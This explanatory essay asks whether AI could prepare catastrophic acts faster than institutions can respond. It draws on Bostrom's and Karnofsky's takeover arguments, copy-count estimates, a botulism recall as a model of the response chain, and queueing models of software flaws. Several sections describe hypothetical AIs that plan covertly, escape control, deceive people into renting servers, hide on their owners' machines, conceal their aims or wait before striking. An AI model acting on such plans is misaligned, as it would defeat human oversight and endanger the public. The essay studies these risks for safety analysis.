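# Can AI prepare faster than people can respond? Research, planning, coordination and persuasion as an advantage over human institutions

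## What does it mean for AI to prepare faster than people can respond?

Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that an AI system, or people using one, could prepare an attack or a seizure of power before human institutions noticed and stopped them. A defensive project at the AI company Anthropic gives a small, harmless example of AI working faster than people can respond. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), its Claude models had found 37,966 candidate security flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code on which much of the internet runs. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had fixed 629.

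Anthropic searched for those flaws to get them fixed, as part of a wider effort that includes its Project Glasswing. Someone else could run the same search and not report what they found. The question is whether AI could let such a party finish preparing a catastrophic act before the people who would have to stop it could respond. The preparation could involve research, planning, coordination and persuasion as well as hacking. This worry predates today's systems. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) described a scenario in which an AI gains influence so quickly that it becomes a dominant power before people can react properly. Sotala also thought that debates over this sudden scenario might distract from slower ones, since an AI that gained power over years or decades would be dangerous too.

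### Preparation and the harmful act

Preparatory activity is work before a harmful act that makes the act possible or more likely to succeed. It includes research, planning, recruiting, coordinating and persuading. For example, thieves who want to steal money through a bank's computers might read about the software the bank uses, look for a flaw in it, write a program that exploits the flaw, and find out which employee approves large transfers. The harmful act, transferring the money, may take only a minute.

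Much of this preparation is legal, or becomes illegal only because of what follows it. A security tester hired by the bank would read the same manuals and look for the same flaw. An AI may not need to break into anything to gather resources, either. Sotala pointed out that a digital mind could buy the computing power it needs, and that an AI might earn money for its owner or set up a front company. Police and regulators usually need some sign of wrongdoing before they may intervene, and this preparation gives them few.

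Most preparation also happens on a computer, where AI can do the work without a robot or a laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that even a system that can only exchange text has some influence on the world if people act on what it writes. It also stresses that evidence for one step of a path to catastrophe is not evidence for the rest. Cognitive ability does not by itself bring physical, economic or political power. If AI drafts a plan in an hour that used to take a month, planning has become faster, but that does not show that anyone can carry the plan out.

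### Who is preparing

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden tampering with AI models, counts such systems among the possible attackers and gives the example of a model that interferes with its successor's training to pass on its own aims. Unlike with a human attacker, we first have to explain where the unwanted aim came from. We also have to explain why it would lead to a bid for power. The usual reason, set out in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so very different mistaken aims could lead to similar preparations. The system would also have to hide from the company that runs it, whose engineers would be the first to respond, rather than the police, and can inspect its work and shut it down.

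A small group of people using AI has a motive from the start but may lack the means. *AI Integrity* argues that AI lets large numbers of moderately skilled attackers pose threats that once required a state's resources, although each of their campaigns may still be cruder than a state's. How much AI adds to what the group could do without it is an empirical question. The group also depends on a tool that someone else made. A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests or close accounts, but these controls don't work on a model whose files anyone can download.

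*Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and companies could misuse the techniques that shape AI behaviour, lists three things a government has that others lack: the power to compel by law, large computing resources, and the means to recruit the best technical people. A state already employs thousands of planners and researchers, so AI may do less to make preparation possible than to reduce the number of people who have to know about the plan and agree to it. If a government is preparing to seize lasting power at home, the police and regulators who might stop it work for that government. An AI that obeys its owners perfectly would not remove this danger, and *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that it would give them an unparalleled concentration of power. The leaders of an AI company who used its models for their own ends would fall between a small group and a state, because they would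 be few but have a lot of computing power.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against giving all these cases one explanation. Misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended and has little autonomy, whereas an explanation involving misaligned AI has to account for both the system's behaviour and the failure of whatever was meant to contain it. Some evidence is also relevant to more cases than other evidence. A finding that AI persuades people well is relevant to every actor, but we can learn little about what a terrorist group or a ministry could do from a finding that some models conceal their aims.

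### Four sources of advantage

An asymmetric advantage is a gain from AI that one side gets and the other gets later, gets less of, or doesn't get at all. It can favour either side. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) applies the phrase to defenders, who received early access to a model that the company was withholding from the public.

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses baking to distinguish some of the ways AI might provide such a gain. A better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. Large-scale preparation also requires coordination, like running a kitchen, so the gain has four possible sources: speed, number of copies, ease of coordination, and quality of thought.

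**Speed** is the most obvious advantage. Sotala calculated that a mind 10% faster than its rival would gain more than a month of extra thinking time a year. The gain is greatest when each step has to wait for the one before, as when a planner tries something, sees the result and revises the plan.

**Copies** are a different kind of gain. Sotala pointed out that raising and training a productive human worker takes two or three decades, while copying a digital one requires only the hardware to run it. He estimated that an AI which took over as many computers as the best malware operators of his day could run about 12,000 copies of itself. That figure depends on a guess about how much computing a mind requires, and the estimates he cites for an AI differ by a factor of a thousand, so the same method could give some 1,200 copies or more than a million. The writer Holden Karnofsky's argument that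 AI systems could defeat humanity relies heavily on numbers of this kind. But copies do not replace speed. The reading-group notes point out that a person working at ten times the normal rate would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The number of copies is also a poor measure of what they can do because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, copies of one model may share the same weaknesses, and each still needs computing power, local information and permission to act.

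**Coordination** often fails in large human undertakings. Sotala drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed that members of a big group tend to leave the work to others even when all of them want the result. Small companies, for example, let a large one pay for lobbying that helps the whole industry. Copies of an AI with a single shared goal would have no reason to free-ride or defect, and they could share any skill that one of them learned. It is uncertain whether existing systems can coordinate this well, since agents that share a model can still misread one another or duplicate work.

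**Quality of thought** means reaching conclusions that people would not reach in practice, however many of them worked on the problem. A possible example is a flaw that Anthropic's model found in wolfSSL, a well-regarded security library used by billions of devices. The model worked out how an attacker could forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a genuine bank. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of such a discovery comes from insight and how much from persistent searching, and the difference may not matter to an attacker.

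Sotala reports James Bach's objection that corporations and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would give them more of what they already have rather than something different in kind. Sotala replied that organisations can add people but cannot make anyone think faster, that they become less efficient as they grow, and that smaller interest groups inside them can take over their goals. The reading-group notes illustrate the slowness with a shop assistant, who can stop someone stealing chewing gum at once, but only because the company worked out its procedures months or years earlier. When a problem arises that no procedure covers, the organisation has to work out its response then.

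### The response chain

Response capacity is how much trouble an institution can notice, understand, decide on and deal with in a given time. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), which covers power, water and other essential services, treats it as a separate dimension of risk and lists thin staffing, immature tools and fragmented procedures among the things that reduce it. An opponent can also use it up on purpose. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a language model writes a plausible but false report of a software flaw in seconds, while an expert may spend hours or days finding out that it is false. Enough of these reports would occupy every expert, even if no real attack took place.

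The work that this capacity pays for runs through a response chain, the steps from a first sign to a working remedy:

1. Notice: someone sees that something may be wrong.
2. Verify: someone checks that the sign is real.
3. Attribute: investigators find the cause, or the culprit.
4. Decide: a person with the authority to act chooses what to do.
5. Act: the institution carries out the decision.
6. Spread the remedy: the fix reaches everyone who needs it.

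A recall of baby formula illustrates this chain. In November 2025 the American company ByHeart withdrew its powdered formula after infants who had drunk it developed botulism, a paralysis caused by a bacterial toxin. The illnesses in the first case counts began on 9 August, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025), but nobody recognised an outbreak until late October. It was then noticed by staff at a Californian state programme, who hear of cases from all over the country because the programme supplies the world's only treatment for the disease, according to the California Department of Public Health's *California Alerted CDC of Multistate Infant Botulism Outbreak* (2025). Chung, Barash and colleagues' *Multistate Infant Botulism Outbreak Associated with Powdered Infant Formula* reports that the programme had just sent the drug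 to three newborns who had all drunk ByHeart. There had been scattered reports since 2023, but the toxin types had matched the usual regional pattern and investigators did not suspect a common source, according to the same paper.

The suspicion grew when laboratory tests showed that a baby in Pennsylvania and another in Rhode Island had type A botulism, which is rare in the eastern United States. The programme alerted the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on 5 November. Two days later the agencies named the formula as the common exposure and decided on a national response. ByHeart recalled two batches on 8 November and everything else on 11 November. Officials acted on the pattern of cases before final laboratory confirmation, which can take two weeks or more. ByHeart made about 1% of the formula sold in the country, but by 10 November, 15 of the 36 treated infants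 who had drunk any powdered formula had drunk ByHeart's.

The alert reached the federal agencies 88 days after the first of those illnesses, and the full recall followed six days later. Quicker meetings would have saved very little time, but a system that picked out the pattern among scattered patients might have saved weeks.

Carrying out the recall went less well than deciding on it. In more than 4,000 store checks, the FDA and its partners found recalled formula at over 175 locations in 36 states, in one case more than three weeks after the recall. In the final count, 48 infants in 17 states had fallen ill. All needed hospital care, and none died. The recall also didn't address the underlying cause. CDC's *Investigation Update on Infant Botulism Outbreak, June 2026* (2026) describes another outbreak, from a different brand, and data that point to a common source of contamination. Even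 so, bacteria are easier to counter than an opponent that can watch the investigators, plant false evidence and change its methods when they get close.

Public health agencies already time themselves on part of this chain. Their 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to respond. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* assessed 1,435 events in Thailand in 2024 and 2025. Staff detected 85% of them in time, notified the authorities in time for 73% and responded in time to 83%, but met all three limits for only 50%. The overall rate can be this low even when each step is usually on time. The result is close to the 52% expected if delays at each stage were independent, which is the product of the three rates.

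### When an advantage matters

Faster preparation is dangerous only if AI speeds up the preparer more than the responder and the difference lasts long enough to be useful.

Suppose a plot takes 100 days to prepare and gives its first visible sign on day 20, and the authorities need 60 days from that sign to stop it. They stop it on day 80, 20 days before it would be carried out. Now suppose AI makes the plotters four times as fast, so that the sign appears on day 5 and they carry out the plot on day 25. If AI shortens the authorities' response only from 60 days to 40, they are ready on day 45, which is 20 days too late. If AI makes the authorities four times as fast as well, they need 15 days and stop the plot on day 20, with five days to spare.

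The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is contributing to faster and larger cyberattacks, mostly by accelerating existing methods. Its effect on how often attacks happen is unknown, because a rise in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection. The report does not settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more, since many of the same abilities serve defence. It does find that the lack of standard ways to assure the quality of AI tools holds back only defenders, because organisations such as hospitals and power companies are slow to adopt tools without that assurance and attackers are not. The size of this difference could matter a good deal, because in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of flaws waiting for repair, speeding up the attackers while the defence stayed fixed raised the rate of successful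 attacks disproportionately.

A widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control does not prove danger. Sienicki and Sienicki write this gap as *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), where *t* is time, and stress that nobody has a common scale for measuring the two quantities. The gap may widen while safeguards with a wide margin remain adequate, or it may have been unsafe all along despite staying the same for years.

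The gap may also close. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but sees danger in an interim period when people find flaws faster than they patch them. The time an attacker needs depends on the act. A fraud may take only an afternoon, while someone planning to seize a government would need the advantage to last through months of preparation, or at least until they controlled the institutions that could have responded.

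## Why might an advantage in preparation lead to catastrophe?

A head start over the police can explain how a single plot succeeds. For a catastrophe, the same advantage has to work against every institution that could step in, and the harm has to be enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reserve the word for events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. Most arguments that AI could cause one rely on four premises:

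1. AI systems will be able to do preparatory work better, faster or in far larger quantities than the people who might stop them.
2. A great deal of that work will serve one harmful aim, either the AI's own or that of the people who control it.
3. Nobody will notice the preparation and stop it in time.
4. The preparer will be able to turn plans, money and software into power over the physical world.

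The best-known arguments assume different advantages for AI. Bostrom's relies on superior intelligence, Karnofsky's on the number of AIs, and one from the research group AI Impacts on speed.

### Superior intelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, from a reading group on the book, summarises them. Strategic skill would let the AI pursue distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation could win it human support or persuade people to release it from their control. It could steal money and hardware by hacking, develop weapons and surveillance through technology research, and pay for everything else through economic productivity. Intelligence amplification would let it make itself more intelligent. An AI that was good enough at AI research might not need all six at the start,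 because it could build the missing skills itself.

Bostrom counted one of these abilities as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that hacked better than any person or company would not yet qualify.

His takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. Second, it becomes the main cause of its own improvement and gains whatever superpowers it lacked. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a robust long-term plan, behaves cooperatively and, if necessary, escapes from human control. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. By the time it begins preparing covertly, the AI already outmatches everyone who might respond, so people would have to intervene earlier, while it was still improving itself.

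Having the power to take over does not give an AI a reason to do so. The philosopher John Danaher's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), includes the claims that the first superintelligence could easily have goals unlike any human's and would probably want more and more resources to achieve them. People are made of useful resources and need many other resources to survive, so the AI could have a reason to act in ways that led to human extinction. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, separates the thesis about power from those about motive, and a reader can accept one without the other.

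*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans dominant. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compared a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be the right comparison.

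### Numbers

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs could defeat humanity even without superhuman intelligence. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we would worry about them, so we should also worry about a similar number of AIs with ordinary human skills.

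He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing a human-level AI might require. He assumes that training the AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Whoever trained it could then use the same amount of computing to run copies:

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years

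That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year. They would equal about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age, within Karnofsky's range of 5 to 10%. He regards this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

The calculation assumes that an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely arrives around 2036 as a single system, and that training it takes vastly more computing power than running it. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run it is ten times Karnofsky's, which would reduce the number of copies to 30 million if nothing else changed. But Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions taken together would give a larger number than his.

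He also assumes that the owner could devote all of this computing power to running copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* criticises a similar assumption about automated AI research. It guesses very roughly that AI companies use 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Little of this computing power is likely to be idle, because demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). But AIs would not need idle machines if they only pretended to work for customers, which Karnofsky thinks they might manage by exploiting flaws in a company's servers.

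### How many AI workers could existing computers run?

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, allows a rough check on Karnofsky's number. It estimates that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That equals the work of 80 million people if a token of AI output is worth as much as a token of human thought. A second method, which counted the tokens a model used on software tasks that take people a known amount of time, gave 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, and only for tasks that AI can do at all. The same hardware could run about 1.2 million copies if each needed 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, as Karnofsky assumed.

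Li and Bye (2026) looked further ahead in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimating the number of AI agents from projected shipments of the memory that AI chips require. They count each continuously running session of a model as one agent. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the full report's range is 33 to 171 million agents running the most capable models at once. Working day and night, these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

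Two other estimates use different methods. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) is based partly on what customers spend on AI, while AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts how a leading company will divide its computers.

| Estimate | Computing power | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Equal to one training run, around 2036 | About 300 million for a year |
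| Epoch AI | OpenAI's hardware for running models, 2025 | 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to 300 million) |
| 01.me | Worldwide, early 2026 | 6.8 million, each working 40 hours a week |
| Li and Bye | AI chips produced worldwide, 2025 to 2027 | Tens to hundreds of millions, or 1.9 billion with a cheaper model |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing power, end of 2027 | About 1 million at 50 times human thinking speed |

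These estimates depend heavily on the method, since 01.me's figure for the whole world is no larger than Epoch AI's for OpenAI alone. Even so, hundreds of millions of AI workers now look plausible worldwide, years before Karnofsky's date, though less plausible for one company. OpenAI used some 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. With the same share of the chips that Li and Bye counted, a company could run about 3 to 26 million of the most capable agents. These agents also can't yet do everything that Karnofsky's remote workers could.

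All these numbers may soon be out of date. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) explains how people could lose control of events ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Advancing AI may make changes happen faster, leaving people less time to notice problems, understand them and choose what to do. The paper compares this to driving, where even perfect brakes can't prevent every collision because the driver needs time to react. Beyond some speed, people would have almost no part in what happened, and a future that people do not choose is likely to be bad for them.

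The argument works with four versions of speed:

- AI systems act much faster than the people they replace.
- Developers produce new AI systems much faster than people produced earlier technologies of similar importance.
- AI systems produce other technologies, such as weapons, much faster than people did before.
- Technology changes society much faster than it used to.

Someone who prepares faster than others can respond has an advantage because they act faster. Faster change in technology or society could overwhelm institutions even if nobody was preparing anything, because regulators who had just learned to deal with one generation of AI would have to start again with the next. Some evidence suggests that AI is developing unusually fast. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the cost of electricity, batteries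 or DNA sequencing ever fell. But falling prices do not show that weapons research or society will change at the same rate.

AI Impacts also lists five counterarguments. AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. Deliberate steering may never have played a large part in civilisation's survival, in which case losing some of it would matter less. The argument also applies to many technologies, and may not help identify the dangerous ones. The destruction of humanity would be extremely rare, so predictions of it need strong evidence, though this objection is weaker against predictions of smaller catastrophes.

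The remaining counterargument, and the most important one here, is that AI will also help people detect and respond to dangers faster. This is probably truer of some steps in the response than of others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that many social processes cannot go arbitrarily fast, because legislatures need time to deliberate and institutions need time to adjust. AI might therefore help an investigator find a culprit within hours but do little to speed up a parliament that has to change the law.

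### Would the AIs share an aim?

Karnofsky sets aside the question of motive and asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, because 300 million AIs that each had a different task would not be a united force.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a world in which this premise fails. Some AIs play the stock market, and others direct traffic or try to win an election for the Democrats. They plan well but don't try to control everything that might affect their goals, because nobody designed them to. Grace also asks what fraction of all AI labour would go to seizing power. If it were a thousandth, Karnofsky's 300 million workers would include 300,000 conspirators, which is a large organisation but a tiny part of the world's workforce.

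Many AIs might end up with one aim because they are copies of the same model and share a flaw. Bostrom's argument suggests that AIs with different goals would seek similar resources, though that could make them rivals as easily as allies. People could also give AIs a shared aim. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI, or with control of AI systems that have secret loyalties. The systems would then need no common purpose of their own, but they would still have to coordinate well, which experiments can test.

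### Could people switch off the servers?

AI systems run on machines that people own, and most of them are in a few places. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The governments of these two countries could in principle shut down most of that computing power.

Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but replies that they would first secure a "headquarters" where nobody could switch them off. They might use deception, threats or rewards to get people to rent servers in their own names, so that the operation looked like an ordinary trading firm. Keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because one that escaped could earn money and rent enough computers to multiply. Even if the authorities found a headquarters,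 they might hesitate to attack it while the scale of the threat was unclear.

This requires the AIs to stay hidden while they grow. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies about 15 AI workers per H100, a chip widely used in data centres. At that rate, a million hidden workers would need nearly 70,000 H100s, which few customers could acquire without attracting attention. A few thousand workers would need only a few hundred chips. The estimate is very uncertain, and better hardware and software will reduce the number of chips required. For now, though, a small operation looks much easier to hide than the enormous population Karnofsky's argument relies on, unless the AIs can work undetected on their owners' machines.

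### Would there be warning signs?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover. Individual AIs might get caught stealing or lying, but he doubts that this would make the world stop using AI. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people may be discontented for years but start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

A warning sign helps only if someone recognises it and acts, as the scattered botulism cases before the ByHeart recall illustrate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, worries that if AI capabilities rise very rapidly, highly capable systems may arrive too soon after the first serious warnings for the evidence to affect research and policy.

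Waiting is another way a hostile AI might avoid giving warnings. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a system that does not age could prefer patience and concealment to a sudden strike. This would be a serious danger, but the AI would no longer be relying on speed. People could use that time to improve their defences and inspect the system, and its owners might replace it with a newer model before it acted.

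### Would rivals keep one another in check?

Because many companies and governments have AI, they might be able to prevent any one of them from taking over. Karnofsky argues that this balance of power would not help if the AIs of different owners cooperated with one another against people, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. His argument applies only if the AIs share an aim. If they remain loyal to their owners, one owner would have to get far enough ahead of all the others to take over.

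Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological or other advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such an advantage is less likely than many people suppose. They argue against the view that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work.

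They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Supporters of a race seem to assume that at some level an AI will give its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with a weaker one, even one just a level below. But a decisive advantage may require a very large lead, such as level 30 against level 15, and no country would gain that lead if its rivals stayed only a level or two behind.

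Rivals might stay close to the leader in AI for several reasons. Pushing the frontier forward may be harder than catching up, partly because a follower can train its own model on the answers of a better one. Rivals can also steal models. AI companies are generally believed to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the most determined and best-equipped states. A country that feared defeat might sabotage its rival's data centres or attack them with missiles. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics may limit how much AI can speed up their manufacture.

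The paper leaves the question open. AI that found better ways to train its successors could create a large lead, unless each improvement was harder to find than the last.

Some of these obstacles to domination are dangerous in themselves. Theft would put powerful models into more hands, and missile strikes on data centres could start a war. Many catastrophes also don't require domination. A group that wanted to kill a great many people would not need the ability to rule the survivors, so the paper's argument counts more against the risk of a takeover than against the risk of misuse.

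### Limits that thinking cannot remove

Grace argues that one brilliant mind can do little alone, and that people owe most of their power to the knowledge and cooperation of a whole society. She gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean.

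This is a strong objection to the idea that one AI slightly cleverer than a person could soon outdo civilisation. It is weaker against Karnofsky's argument, because hundreds of millions of AI workers would be comparable to a society. Grace also accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But large numbers would not remove every bottleneck. Grace suggests that science might become extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main constraint, which excludes medicine. Some problems, such as forecasting the weather far ahead, may be impossible to solve with any amount of intelligence, and a plot that depended on the reactions of millions of people might be similarly hard to plan.

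Karnofsky argues that AIs could recruit people to act for them and operate robots or military equipment remotely. How much they could do this way depends partly on what people allow. Grace notes that AIs may be unable to own property or receive wages, and that people may not trust them with important work. These limits will offer much less protection if businesses and armies put AI in charge of vehicles, factories and weapons anyway.

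### Which premises can be checked?

The amount of AI labour is an empirical question, as Grace stresses, and the estimates of the number of AI workers are a first attempt to answer it. Researchers can also measure how much AI speeds up research, how well agents coordinate, how persuasive they are, and how long institutions take to notice misconduct and act on it. Security experts can test whether a company's defences would stop a thief.

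Motives are harder to check, because a model that concealed its aims well would pass many of the tests meant to reveal them. Nobody can safely test whether a large population of AIs could overpower civilisation, and no historical example shows how large a lead would give a decisive strategic advantage. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat arguments about power-seeking AI as conditional, and separate evidence from existing systems from extrapolation to future ones.

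Grace proposes testing the argument another way, by replacing AI with corporations throughout. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to destroy humanity. Anyone who accepts the argument for AI but not for corporations has to explain the difference. One difference is the limit on thinking speed that Sotala pointed out. Another is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from within.

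## When does speeding up one side overwhelm the other?

An AI that does one task ten times faster rarely finishes a whole job ten times faster, because the job includes other tasks. This applies to both attackers and defenders, but one side may gain much more than the other. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, can be used to calculate each side's gain, but it covers only one plot and one response at a time. Many institutions have limited staff to handle a constant stream of problems, so queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is a better guide for them.

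### The steps that stay slow

Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary use were housekeeping, such as managing data. These seemed to have to run one after another, so extra processors would not speed them up. He concluded that effort spent on speeding up the parallel part of the work was wasted unless the sequential part became faster by nearly as much.

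His paper had no equations, but the law now has a standard form. Suppose a fraction *p* of a job's time goes on steps that AI makes *s* times faster, while the other steps take as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The following numbers are invented. AI makes two steps of a response ten times faster, and does the same for an attacker's research.

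| | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| **Response** | | |
| Notice | 10 | 1 |
| Verify | 5 | 0.5 |
| Decide | 10 | 10 |
| Deploy the remedy | 25 | 25 |
| Total | **50** | **36.5** |
| **Attack** | | |
| Research | 40 | 4 |
| Physical work | 10 | 10 |
| Total | **50** | **14** |

Both sides have equally good AI, but the attacker becomes 3.6 times as fast and the responders only 1.4 times, because AI speeds up the research that took 80% of the attacker's time but only the noticing and verifying that took 30% of the responders'. Even if AI did its share instantly, the responders would still have 35 days of work and the attacker 10. The responders couldn't catch up by also deciding instantly, because deploying the remedy alone takes 25 days.

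The advantage disappears if the attack is mostly physical. If an attack takes 10 days of research and 40 of physical work, and AI cuts the research to one day, the attacker would still need 41 days, longer than the response. By Amdahl's law, the side that does a larger share of its work on a computer gains more from AI, and which side that is differs between a fraud and a bombing.

Deciding may be the hardest step to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would follow if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. It points out that if everything in history accelerated equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But people and their institutions would not accelerate. The essay compares their position to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the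 Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. The essay accepts that AI advisers could help significantly, though someone would still have to understand the advice and agree to act on it.

Amdahl's law also assumes that each step waits for the one before and that the amount of work is fixed. Responders can sometimes work on two steps at once. If they began preparing the remedy while their superiors were still deciding whether to use it, the response in the example could fall to 26.5 days. Attackers can use AI to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. An attacker who used to study one target in 40 days could study ten in the same time, and the responders would have ten problems to deal with.

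### A queue of software flaws

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* treats software flaws as customers in a queue. A flaw joins the queue when someone discovers or creates it, and leaves when maintainers patch the software to remove it or an attacker exploits it, whichever happens first. The flaws still waiting form the backlog. Maintainers can patch only a limited number of flaws in a given time, but attackers exploit more as the backlog grows because they have more targets.

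The main result follows from counting what goes in and what comes out. Let λ be the number of flaws that arrive per day, μ the number that maintainers can patch per day, and *E* the number that attackers exploit per day. (The model works with any unit of time.) Over a long period, as many flaws must leave as arrive, because a growing backlog attracts more exploits until the two are equal. As long as the backlog never empties, maintainers always have something to patch and work at full capacity. So λ = μ + *E*, or

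*E* = λ − μ

In the paper's example, 5 flaws arrive per day and maintainers can patch 2.5, so attackers exploit the other 2.5. In two variations, AI makes events four times faster, either on both sides or only on the attackers' side.

| | Arrivals per day | Patched per day | Exploited per day | Average backlog | Exploited, as printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 2.06 |
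| Both sides four times faster | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 8.24 |
| Only the attack side four times faster | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 175 | 13.23 |

The printed figures cannot be right for a steady state. If 5 flaws arrive a day and maintainers patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5, so the printed 2.06 leaves almost half a flaw a day unaccounted for. In both columns, though, accelerating both sides fourfold multiplies the exploited flaws by four, while accelerating only the attack side multiplies them by more than four (seven by the balance, 6.4 by the printed figures). The second increase is more than fourfold because the maintainers were already working at capacity, so attackers get all 15 extra flaws.

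"The attack side" includes the arrival of new flaws. Suppose attackers exploited each open flaw four times as fast, but flaws still arrived at 5 a day. The backlog would fall from 100 to 25, but attackers would still exploit 2.5 flaws a day, because maintainers would still fix the other 2.5. Once maintainers are overloaded, the number of successful attacks in this model depends on how fast flaws appear, and faster attackers only exploit them sooner.

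### Why keeping pace may not be enough

When both sides work four times as fast, attackers still exploit half of all flaws, and the backlog stays the same size. But four times as many flaws pass through the backlog each year, so attackers exploit four times as many. To keep exploited flaws at 2.5 a day, maintainers would have to patch 17.5 a day, seven times as many as before.

Whether it is worse for software flaws to arrive faster depends on what else has sped up. If they arrive faster because people are writing four times as much software, the harm per program has not changed, and society has more software. But a hospital that takes three weeks to recover from an attack will probably still take about three weeks, and it can be attacked again before it has finished. When victims recover at human speed, the yearly total is a better measure than the harm per program.

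A later model makes equal acceleration look even worse. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that can each be exploited many times. Each active attacker attracts others and leaves after one exploit, so the number of attackers at a flaw grows if they join faster than they leave. Defenders must discover a flaw before they can patch it. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their effective patching rate, which is their patching capacity minus the arrival rate of flaws.

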